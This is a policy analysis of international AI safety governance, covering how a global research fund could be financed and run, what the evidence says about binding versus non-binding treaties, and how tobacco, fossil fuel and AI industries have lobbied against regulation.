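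*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's plan for a joint laboratory, explains where the money would come from, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not. The laboratory would raise capital from sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors, and earn income by licensing its technology. It would not need annual contributions, but if it had to repay investors, it would face some of the same commercial pressure as the companies.

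The most ambitious version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. MAGIC would develop advanced AI, and its member states would fund it together, share its benefits and ban everyone else from similar work. Companies could still build AI for narrower purposes. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to such a ban.

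One objection to a joint frontier laboratory is its cost. CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, while Amazon alone plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026. A laboratory with CERN's budget could study advanced models but would struggle to train one as capable as the leading companies' best. That would change if governments also stopped those companies from moving ahead, as the MAGIC proposal calls for.

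Secrecy is a more basic problem, because CERN publishes its results and a frontier AI laboratory could not safely publish its model weights. Under the MAGIC proposal, the facility would be highly secure. Tighter security would leave outside scientists less able to check its work and make it less like CERN.

MAGIC would also concentrate a lot of power. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI systems could gain a large military or economic advantage, so governments would fight over its voting rules. CERN's rule of one vote per state would probably be unacceptable to the United States and China, and weighting votes by contributions would leave most of the world dependent on a few rich members. A research fund avoids this problem because it never controls the most powerful systems.

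### Who would pay $1 billion a year?

An AI fund of $1 billion a year would be somewhat smaller than CERN's budget. If every member of the United Nations joined, governments could split the cost by the UN's scale of assessments or by each country's share of world economic output. The table uses the UN scale for 2025 to 2027 and rounded shares of output from the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025.

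| Country | UN scale | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $220 million | $260 million |
| China | $200 million | $165 million |
| Japan | $69 million | $37 million |
| Germany | $57 million | $43 million |
| United Kingdom | $40 million | $34 million |
| India | $11 million | $35 million |

The UN scale caps the American share at 22 per cent and gives discounts to poorer countries, so India would pay less than a third of what it would owe based on output alone. Governments already use this scale, which is a practical advantage. Neither method accounts for where AI companies are. Japan would pay more than Britain under both, even though Britain has the larger AI safety institute and is home to much of Google DeepMind.

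A levy on technology companies' investment would put the cost on the industry. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $725 million, and about 0.14 per cent would raise the full $1 billion. It would now raise somewhat more, because Amazon has since increased its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune) and Alphabet has increased its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE). At 0.1 per cent, Amazon would owe about $220 million, roughly as much as the United States would under the UN scale.

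The revenue would be unstable. The same four companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, so the levy would have raised only $410 million that year. A collapse in AI investment could force the fund to stop projects halfway through. The fund could reduce this risk by saving part of its income in good years.

Deciding what to tax would also be difficult. Amazon's investment includes warehouses, and much of the four companies' data centre capacity serves ordinary websites. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they would pay only indirectly, through higher prices. A charge on advanced AI chips would be more precise, and easier to collect because few companies make them. But chip makers would lobby against it, and governments might exempt their own producers.

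### If a large payer leaves

Suppose the fund uses the UN scale and the United States leaves. The fund would lose $220 million of its $1 billion budget. To replace that money, the other members would each have to pay 28 per cent more. China's contribution would rise from $200 million to $256 million, which is above the UN cap of 22 per cent of the budget for any one state. If the fund kept that cap, China would pay $220 million and everyone else would pay about 34 per cent more than before, so Britain's contribution would rise from $40 million to $54 million.

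CERN covered a tiny gap this way in 2022. After the Russian invasion, it excused Ukraine from 500,000 francs of its contribution and raised the other members' payments in proportion, according to CERN. A gap of 22 per cent would be far harder to fill. If China left as well, the remaining members would have to pay 72 per cent more, and many would probably prefer a smaller fund.

A levy is even more vulnerable to an American departure. All four companies in the example are American, and much of their investment is in the United States. If Congress refused to pass the tax, or repealed it, most of the money would disappear.

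A treaty could combine the two methods by setting a fixed share for each government and letting it choose how to raise the money. The United States could cover its $220 million with a levy of about 0.03 per cent on the four companies' investment, while a country without large AI companies could pay from general taxation. If the levy fell short, the government would owe the difference.

Under CERN's rule on notice, a departing state would keep paying for between one and two more years, giving the fund time to finish projects or find new donors. CERN's convention needed ratification by seven states, including Switzerland, that together owed at least 75 per cent of the contributions before it could take effect. With the same percentage, an AI fund on the UN scale could start without the United States, but not if China stayed out as well.

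Governments could start shared research before ratifying a treaty. A temporary council was planning CERN under a 1952 agreement before its convention existed. Harris and Deb want philanthropists to pay for a similar interim institution for AI, which would start work internationally while governments negotiate. Donors could also pay for a safety fund's first grants, though governments might then feel less pressure to take over the funding.

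### Grants, computing power, access or a laboratory

| Use of the money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Supports many groups with different ideas | Outside researchers may lack computing power and access to the best models |
| Shared computing power | Allows large experiments outside companies | Expensive, and users may also advance capabilities |
| Access to frontier models | Lets outsiders study the systems that matter most | Needs companies' consent or a law |
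| Central laboratory | Offers secure facilities and permanent staff | High fixed costs and one set of priorities |

A fund of $1 billion a year could give 1,000 research teams $1 million each. Its budget would be nearly twice what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. There are probably not enough qualified teams to use that much money well at first, and new researchers take several years to develop, so the fund could begin with smaller budgets and pay for training. Groups studying the misuse of AI might be early candidates for funding. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that public-interest research on how attackers could use AI in cyberspace receives less support than it needs.

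Computing power would use up the money quickly. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for each advanced chip, $300 million would rent nearly 14,000 chips for a year. That is enough for many experiments on medium-sized models, but the largest companies' clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. Applicants would need to explain why their work improves safety more than capabilities, and reviewers would sometimes get this wrong.

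Giving researchers access to frontier models costs relatively little, mainly for secure computers, office space and staff to supervise visitors. But no grant can make a company provide this access, as the limits on OpenAI's outside assessors show. A treaty could require each party to pass a law that gives approved researchers access. Access is the only item in the table for which a binding duty would probably achieve more than additional money.

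A central laboratory makes most sense where researchers need to share physical equipment. For example, Chinese and American engineers could take turns trying to fool a device that checks what an AI chip has been used for. Each side would then have more reason to trust the result than if the other had tested the device alone. The laboratory could be small and would not need to train frontier models, so it would avoid most of the objections to MAGIC.

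### Choosing projects

Politicians would want a say in a fund that spends $1 billion a year, but they are poorly qualified to judge proposals on interpretability. A sensible division would let governments set the total budget and broad research areas while scientists choose the projects. CERN's convention sets up separate committees for science policy and finance, and forbids its staff to take instructions from governments.

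Averaging reviewers' scores, the usual way to choose proposals, could be a mistake for a treaty's research fund. Suppose one proposal gets 7 out of 10 from all four reviewers, and another gets 9, 9, 3 and 3. The first wins, with an average of 7 against 6. But only one approach to alignment has to succeed, and the proposal that divides experts may have the better chance of an important discovery. The fund could reserve part of its budget for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supports.

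Governments will also want their own researchers to receive a fair share. If every country got back exactly what it paid, the fund would amount to a set of national programmes overseen by an international committee. A looser rule, such as a minimum for each region over several years, would undermine the shared programme less. Governments would probably insist on some rule like this, since domestic spending is a large part of ITER's appeal.

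Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid because the field is small. Many of the best reviewers work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to apply for the same grants. The fund could make reviewers publish their financial interests and exclude them from decisions about their employers, colleagues and competitors. Companies that paid a levy might demand seats on the committee. Their advice could be useful, but a vote would let them steer money away from research that might lead to stricter rules.

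### Dangerous findings

A safety researcher may discover something that others could misuse, such as an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. A duty to publish everything, like CERN's, would then be dangerous. The European Space Agency's convention is slightly more flexible, because it gives the scientists responsible for an experiment a chance to use the results before the agency has to publish them.

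CERN and ESA both have exceptions for national security. CERN's members can refuse to share information they already possess, and ESA's members can withhold information they obtained outside the agency. Neither exception covers results that the shared research itself produces, so similar exceptions would not resolve an AI fund's hardest decisions, which would be about those results.

An AI fund could publish its research by default, perhaps within six months, and let a small technical panel restrict the details of dangerous findings. The panel would first warn the affected developers and share the method with approved evaluators. It would also need to review each restriction after a fixed period, because a flaw may become harmless once developers have fixed it. Without these reviews, companies could use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Rival governments would all need access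 to the panel's decisions, or each might suspect the others of keeping useful discoveries to themselves.

### Public money that replaces private money

A company that pays a levy may cut its own safety budget because it feels it has already done its part. Governments could likewise provide less new money by counting national programmes, such as Britain's Alignment Project, towards their contributions.

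Companies would probably first cut research that is expensive and brings in no revenue, so the fund might pay for projects that companies had reluctantly supported themselves. Giving companies a discount on the levy for their own safety research would reduce the temptation to cut it, but would also reward them for relabelling product testing as safety research.

The fund could limit how much private spending it replaces by concentrating on work such as verification, where companies spend little. Governments would also need to start collecting figures on companies' safety spending before the first grant. Otherwise, nobody could tell how much of the $1 billion paid for new research and how much paid for work that companies had previously funded.

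## Do binding treaties achieve more than non-binding agreements?

Binding treaties do not reliably achieve more than non-binding agreements. Researchers have found that treaties outside trade and finance have little measurable effect on average, and governments often promise more when the promise is not legally binding. Legal force seems most useful when a treaty also has penalties or requires regular payments, and a research fund could have both.

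### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched for every quantitative study of a treaty's effects and found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. Those 82 contained 199 estimates and covered 53 treaties. They judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias.

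The studies measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 2, and another finds that a treaty raised trade by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 15. Both score 2. The score shows how clearly a study detected an effect but gives little information about the effect's size. Large datasets tend to produce higher scores, and trade economists have a lot of data, so this may explain part of the result.

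Trade and finance treaties had consistently positive effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. A few were associated with harm, such as a rise in child labour in countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties to gain diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face little penalty for breaking them.

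Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature associated with better results. This means a specific penalty that a court, committee or similar body can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. According to its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the team had planned to examine enforcement before it saw the results, so the finding is less likely to have come from trying many comparisons.

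The evidence that enforcement helps outside trade and finance comes from only two environmental treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 treaties did. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. They may be right, but two treaties are too few to support so general a claim.

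The review is even less informative about AI. It has no category for technology, and it cannot show whether enforcement would have helped the security treaties, because none of them had an enforcement mechanism. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some fields may lack good studies. Arms control is a likely example, since nobody can count the wars that a treaty prevented.

The review also tests only whether treaties had an effect, not whether they achieved more than non-binding agreements. However, studies found larger effects when they measured them soon after governments signed a treaty than after ratification or entry into force. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may matter more than the law that follows. If so, a non-binding agreement could produce much of the same benefit.

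### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments keep most of their treaty promises, but that is weak evidence that treaties work. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, yet the whale population collapsed because the quotas were too high.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments mostly choose to make promises they can easily keep. It compares this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. That does not show that rehearsals are useless. To judge a treaty, one needs to know its depth, which is how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

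Suppose two governments each promise to spend $100 million a year on AI safety research.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have spent without the treaty | $95 million | $40 million |
| Promised | $100 million | $100 million |
| Spent | $100 million | $80 million |
| Share of promise kept | 100% | 80% |
| Extra research | $5 million | $40 million |

Government A has a perfect record and Government B is in breach, but the treaty got eight times as much extra research from B.

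Deeper promises are also more tempting to break, so they need stronger punishment. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut it by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. The largest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent, and only if each threatens to abandon the agreement for ever should the other cheat. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern should hold wherever cheating becomes more profitable as the promise grows.

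The history of arms control fits the argument fairly well. The 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious and was breached much more often. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

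Trade agreements show governments adding enforcement as their promises became deeper. Under the old rules, a government could block a ruling against it, and members had used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. (The United States later blocked appointments to the appeals body, which stopped working in 2019, so even strong enforcement depends on the members' continued support.)

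The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet weapons without any formal penalty for violations. They reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so comparing Soviet behaviour before and after the treaty exaggerates the treaty's depth. But the two sides signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's missile sites, which suggests that good verification can sometimes substitute for penalties.

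Downs and colleagues count even the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. This is plausible for rich countries, some of which would have gained from acting alone, but much less plausible for China and India, which joined only after donors had agreed to pay.

### Breaches that money can repair

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who see broken promises mainly as a management problem. Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the best-known case for this view in *On Compliance*. They argue that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Violations more often occur because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the changes take longer than the treaty allows.

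Lack of capacity is the cause of non-compliance that money can most directly fix. A government may ratify a treaty in good faith and then find that it has too few inspectors, no suitable equipment or no budget. Punishing it would make matters worse. Russia, for example, missed the deadline for ending CFC production and closed its plants after donors had helped to pay.

A 1972 treaty allowed the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the "periphery" of its territory. It built some up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably too far, and the United States did not react. It then built another about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes note that some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had encouraged this decision. The case supports their point about vague wording, but it also suggests that a government may use vague wording to test what other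 parties will tolerate.

Chayes and Chayes accept that nobody can measure how well governments comply in general. They assume that governments tend to comply, and give reasons for the assumption. One is that officials have little time to reconsider every duty, so they usually follow a rule once it exists. This is a good argument for assessed contributions, because a government can pay its dues every year as a matter of routine, whereas a pledge requires somebody to make the case for each new payment. Routine doesn't guarantee payment, however, and the United States left the World Health Organization without paying what it owed.

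Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy and identified only 40 theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about whether to keep it. They take this as a sign that deliberate breaches are rare. The finding is equally consistent with the view of Downs and colleagues that governments rarely sign anything inconvenient.

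The two explanations probably apply to different breaches. A useful test is whether a breach would end if someone else paid for compliance. Russia's breach ended when others paid, but a shortage of money didn't cause Japan to build its oversized cruiser, and a subsidy would presumably have bought a larger navy.

### Many members or demanding duties

Barrett argues that treaties must enforce themselves, which also limits how much they can require. In the models of his *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a treaty lasts only if no member does better by leaving, and it tends to attract many members only when it adds little to what they would have done separately. Where cooperation would bring large gains, each country also has more to gain by leaving the work to others, so few join. Negotiators may therefore have to accept fewer members to get stronger commitments.

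A simplified example shows how this could affect a research fund. Suppose five governments are deciding whether to join. As with the five developers earlier, a government that pays 100 gets 40 of the benefit itself, so its net cost is 60. If they stay out, the five governments lose trade or time on a shared computing cluster, for example, and these losses are worth 60, 45, 36, 18 and 12 to them. Each government joins if its net cost is no higher than its loss from staying out.

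| Payment required from each member | Governments that join | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 75 | 2 | 150 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 |

The fund raises the most when three governments join and the required payment is moderately demanding. Persuading the last two governments to join would reduce the total, because everyone's payment would have to fall.

A fund can reduce this trade-off by charging members different amounts. If each government in the example paid the most it would accept, all five would join and the fund would raise 285. No real formula could match exactly what each government is willing to pay, but the United Nations scale at least doesn't hold every member's payment to what the most reluctant one would accept.

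A limit on dangerous AI systems leaves less room for exceptions. If a treaty let a reluctant country train systems that others could not, developers might move there, and an accident could still harm everyone.

Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties negotiated by smaller groups appeared to have larger effects, which is consistent with the trade-off. Poirier told Nautilus that agreements among about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds. This may be because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. It may also be because members of small groups already agree with each other, in which case some might have acted without a treaty.

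### The case for non-binding agreements

Non-binding agreements are much faster to put in place. National AI safety institutes formed their network without waiting for parliamentary approval, while the Council of Europe's AI convention still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on whether the tobacco treaty could be a model for other health problems, names cost and the risk of failure as the main disadvantages of treaties, and adds that any benefits come relatively far in the future.

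Governments increasingly avoid these delays by making non-binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, 2023) assembled more than 3,000 that American officials had made with foreign governments. It found that such agreements had become more common and included some of the most important recent American commitments. American officials traditionally did not have to report them to Congress or publish them. This makes them convenient for a president and hard for anyone else to check, so their growth is not evidence that they work better.

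Non-binding agreements are also easier to revise. The institutes can change a joint testing method as soon as they agree on a better one, whereas an amendment to a treaty may need ratification by dozens of states. Treaties can avoid some of this delay, as the Montreal Protocol does with its adjustments. But they have no similar way to include companies, which can sign only non-binding agreements, as Chinese and American companies did in Seoul.

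Non-binding agreements can also be more ambitious. Chayes and Chayes cite the care governments take in drafting treaties as evidence that governments feel bound by them. The same care leads governments to remove anything they might fail to deliver.

The standard environmental example is the North Sea, where governments had made slow progress under binding pollution treaties. In 1987 their ministers pledged in a non-binding declaration to roughly halve the nutrients and dangerous chemicals entering sensitive parts of the sea by 1995. The governments largely achieved the phosphorus cut but missed the nitrogen cut by a wide margin. In *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff concluded from this and other cases that non-binding commitments can be more ambitious than binding ones and change behaviour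 more.

Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad (2006) reached a more mixed conclusion in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*. They found that governments set ambitious goals more easily in non-binding forums, but that binding rules helped more in carrying them out. In the North Sea case, for example, the European Union passed laws on sewage and farm pollution in 1991, after the ministers' declaration. These case studies cannot show the typical effect of either type of agreement, partly because governments may choose the non-binding form when they already intend to act.

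Some non-binding agreements achieve almost nothing. In 2010, the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries with shortages. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* surveyed well-placed people in four rich countries four years later. Most said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Researchers had received much the same answer 11 months after the code was adopted. Following the code meant giving up useful workers, and countries faced no penalty for ignoring it and received no payment for complying.

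### Paying for research and limiting development

A duty to pay for research should need weaker enforcement than a limit on developing AI. A government that withholds a $220 million contribution saves only that amount, while one that secretly breaks a limit on training might gain a military or commercial lead worth far more. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, the threat of losing a vote or access to a shared cluster might be enough to make a government pay its contribution but would hardly deter a secret training run.

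Missed payments are also easy to see, because the fund's accounts show who has paid by the due date. But visibility alone may achieve little, given Hoffman and colleagues' finding on transparency and Britain's public cut to its Green Climate Fund pledge. A research treaty would do better to specify the consequence of a missed payment in advance and apply it automatically.

A duty to share results is harder to check. If a government laboratory finds a way to detect deception in a model and keeps it secret, other members may never know there was anything to share. Retaliation is also difficult. Members of a trade agreement can raise tariffs against one country that cheats, but members of an AI safety treaty cannot withdraw a published safety method from one country. They could withhold only the benefits controlled under the treaty, such as computing time or early access to sensitive results.

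Chayes and Chayes' argument about capacity matters little for the largest contributors, since the United States and China can afford any sum that negotiators have discussed. It matters more when countries apply the research, because a country with no specialists in AI testing could not enforce a common standard even if it wanted to. A fund could pay to train those specialists.

The case for binding law is stronger for limits than for research funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that all companies selling made-to-order genetic material should have to screen their orders, because an unregulated seller anywhere can become a safe haven. It therefore favors binding international rules, but accepts that governments are unlikely to agree on them at present. A limit on dangerous AI faces the same problem, since a country that refused to join could become a safe haven.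 If a large country refused to join a research fund, the fund would have less money, but its discoveries would still be useful.

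## How does industry opposition weaken treaties, and where do AI companies stand?

Industries have weakened treaties by lobbying the delegates who write them, suing the governments that carry them out and persuading powerful states not to join. AI companies use some of these methods against domestic laws, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for binding national rules. Neither appears to have offered to pay into an international fund for safety research.

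### How tobacco companies fought their treaty

In the late 1990s, as governments prepared to negotiate the tobacco convention, the largest cigarette companies (Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International) planned a rival worldwide voluntary code, with an independent body to audit it. Hadii Mamudu, Ross Hammond and Stanton Glantz reconstructed the plan from internal company documents in *Project Cerberus* (2008). The companies announced marketing standards in September 2001, but without the independent auditor. Governments adopted the treaty anyway in 2003. The White House accord of 2026 also promises outside auditors for AI companies, so it matters whether all six signatories appoint them.

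Once the treaty was in force, the companies lobbied the delegations to its conferences. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris International documents describing the campaign. The company courted trade, finance and agriculture officials, who tend to care more about tobacco revenue than health officials do, and wanted more of them in national delegations. It replied that speaking to governments was a normal part of its business.

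Tobacco companies also sued governments. In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay under an investment treaty, objecting to health warnings that covered 80 per cent of the packet and to a rule that allowed only one version of each brand. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. A similar case against Australia's plain packaging failed in 2015 because the company had rearranged its ownership to gain a treaty's protection once the dispute was foreseeable.

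Even a failed lawsuit can delay a law. New Zealand announced plain tobacco packaging in 2013 but did not pass the law until 2016, partly because ministers wanted to see how the legal challenges to Australia's law ended. A country with a small legal budget has even more reason to wait.

To counter this pressure, Article 5.3 of the convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines for the article, on the premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. The guidelines advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, keep people with tobacco interests out of policy jobs, and give the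 companies no special incentives.

The evidence that Article 5.3 works is limited. Gary Fooks and colleagues (2017) found in *Controlling Corporate Influence in Health Policy Making?* that most parties had carried out the guidelines only partly or not at all. Much of the lobbying in the Philip Morris documents took place after 2008, so the rule did not stop it. It can still help officials who want to resist. The Philippines, for example, turned the guidelines into civil service rules in 2010, which gives an official a reason to refuse a meeting. But governments that adopt strict rules were probably already more determined to control tobacco, so it is hard to say how much the rules achieve.

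### How the Global Climate Coalition kept one country out

American oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. It raised doubts about climate science and predicted heavy economic costs so that the United States would reject binding limits, and it did not need to persuade other governments.

The coalition's own scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basis for the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". They also rebutted the main arguments of climate sceptics, but the coalition removed that part before distributing the document.

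In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the economy. That autumn the coalition and its allies made the same objection in an advertising campaign costing about $13 million. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. According to State Department notes for a meeting with the coalition that year, Bush had done so "in part, based on input from you".

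The notes are unusually direct evidence of influence, though officials may flatter the people they are about to meet. A unanimous Senate vote suggests that the protocol would have struggled even without the coalition. Labour unions feared job losses, and many senators thought it unfair to exempt China.

The coalition lost members as the science became harder to dispute. BP left in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and the coalition closed in 2002. By then the United States was out of the protocol. An AI research fund would be vulnerable to the same tactic because one country would owe about a fifth of the fund's budget and is home to most of the leading developers.

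### How a few states stalled the plastics treaty

CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish. They still have no text. The main dispute is whether to limit the production of new plastic, which is made mostly from oil and gas, or only to manage waste better.

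The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, counted 143 fossil fuel and chemical lobbyists at the session in Nairobi in 2023 and 234 in Geneva in August 2025. The second figure was about the same as the combined delegations of the European Union and its 27 members. The group used the official list of participants, so it could have missed people who did not disclose their employer. The number of lobbyists is also weak evidence of their influence, and some large packaged-goods companies have lobbied for a strong treaty.

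The most effective obstruction came from governments with petrochemical industries. At the 2023 plastics treaty talks in Paris, Saudi Arabia, supported by Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged the usual rule that lets negotiators decide by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. According to Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*, the argument took up two of the five days, and negotiators then put the rule in brackets to mark it as not agreed. They have never used the rule. Oil-producing countries did the same to the climate convention's voting rule in 1991, and it is still in brackets.

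Without a vote, any country can block a decision. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Dialogue Earth that the mere possibility of a vote encourages countries to compromise, because nobody wants to lose. He is probably right, but a vote might not have led to limits on production. About 100 countries want them, and 184 took part in the talks. If all 184 voted, a two-thirds majority would take 123 votes. The 100 would win only if at most 50 countries voted against them and the rest abstained.

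Governments also disagree about money. Many developing countries want a new fund under the plastics treaty, while richer ones have generally preferred to use existing bodies such as the Global Environment Facility. The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* (2026) lists finance among the main divisions, along with the choice between binding global rules and voluntary national measures. The two disputes are connected because a country that expects no help paying for new rules has more reason to side with those that oppose them.

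The plastics treaty talks in Geneva ended without agreement in August 2025, and the chair later resigned. Governments met for one day in February 2026 to elect officers, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. The new chair, Julio Cordano, has since held informal meetings with the heads of delegations. *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (News, 2026) reports that campaigners and the media were shut out of the September meeting.

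In December 2026, Cordano published a revised guide for negotiators that includes wording they could use to exclude production from the treaty. The guide also says the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", though Cordano maintains that this does not cover plastic products. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit, while the European Union will not accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The American plastics industry called the guide a positive procedural step but still objects to rules on chemicals, and Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* condemned the guide.

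Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and Cordano thinks a deal is possible there. If he gets one by leaving out production, the industry will have protected its most important interest without blocking the treaty. The equivalent in AI would be a convention that endorsed safety research but did not cover the training of frontier models.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies do most of their lobbying at home. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure includes payments from many clients that only use AI. The federal lobbying totals that individual companies report also cover subjects other than AI.

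| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter |
| Nvidia | $5 million to $6 million, depending on the count | $2.2 million in the third quarter |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $5.6 million in nine months |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $3.8 million in nine months |

Most of the figures for 2025 come from the campaign group Issue One, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Quartz (2026) is the source for Anthropic's 2025 spending. Meta's figure for early 2026 comes from Tech Oversight (2026), another campaign group. The nine-month totals add the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) to the third-quarter filings in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

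Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $9.4 million in those nine months, nearly as much as the AI Safety Fund's total of about $10 million. They can evidently afford regular payments of this size when they expect to benefit.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying spending does not show what a company asked for. Some lobbying might even help safety research. For instance, OpenAI raised the question of antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies can worry that agreeing on safety measures would break competition law. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that the companies were trying both to deter regulation and to win government support for their businesses.

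Much larger sums went into the congressional elections of November 2026. Two networks of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, took opposite sides on AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| **Main backers** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and supporters of AI safety |
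| **Spent** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The success rates in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The group's clearest victory was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

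Despite the victory, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. Voters were also turning against the industry, and two-thirds said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies.

Opponents of regulation still have an advantage, because stopping a law is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future noted that AI regulation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present.

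### State laws and the European code

The technology industry's main aim in Washington has been a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. Supporters have tried several ways to achieve this.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | A similar measure in the annual defence bill | Republican leaders dropped it |
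| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | It cannot repeal a state law, and several states objected |
| June 2026 | A draft bill to stop states regulating how AI is built for three years | Its sponsors introduced another bill in July, and one of them is rewriting it to keep stricter state laws |

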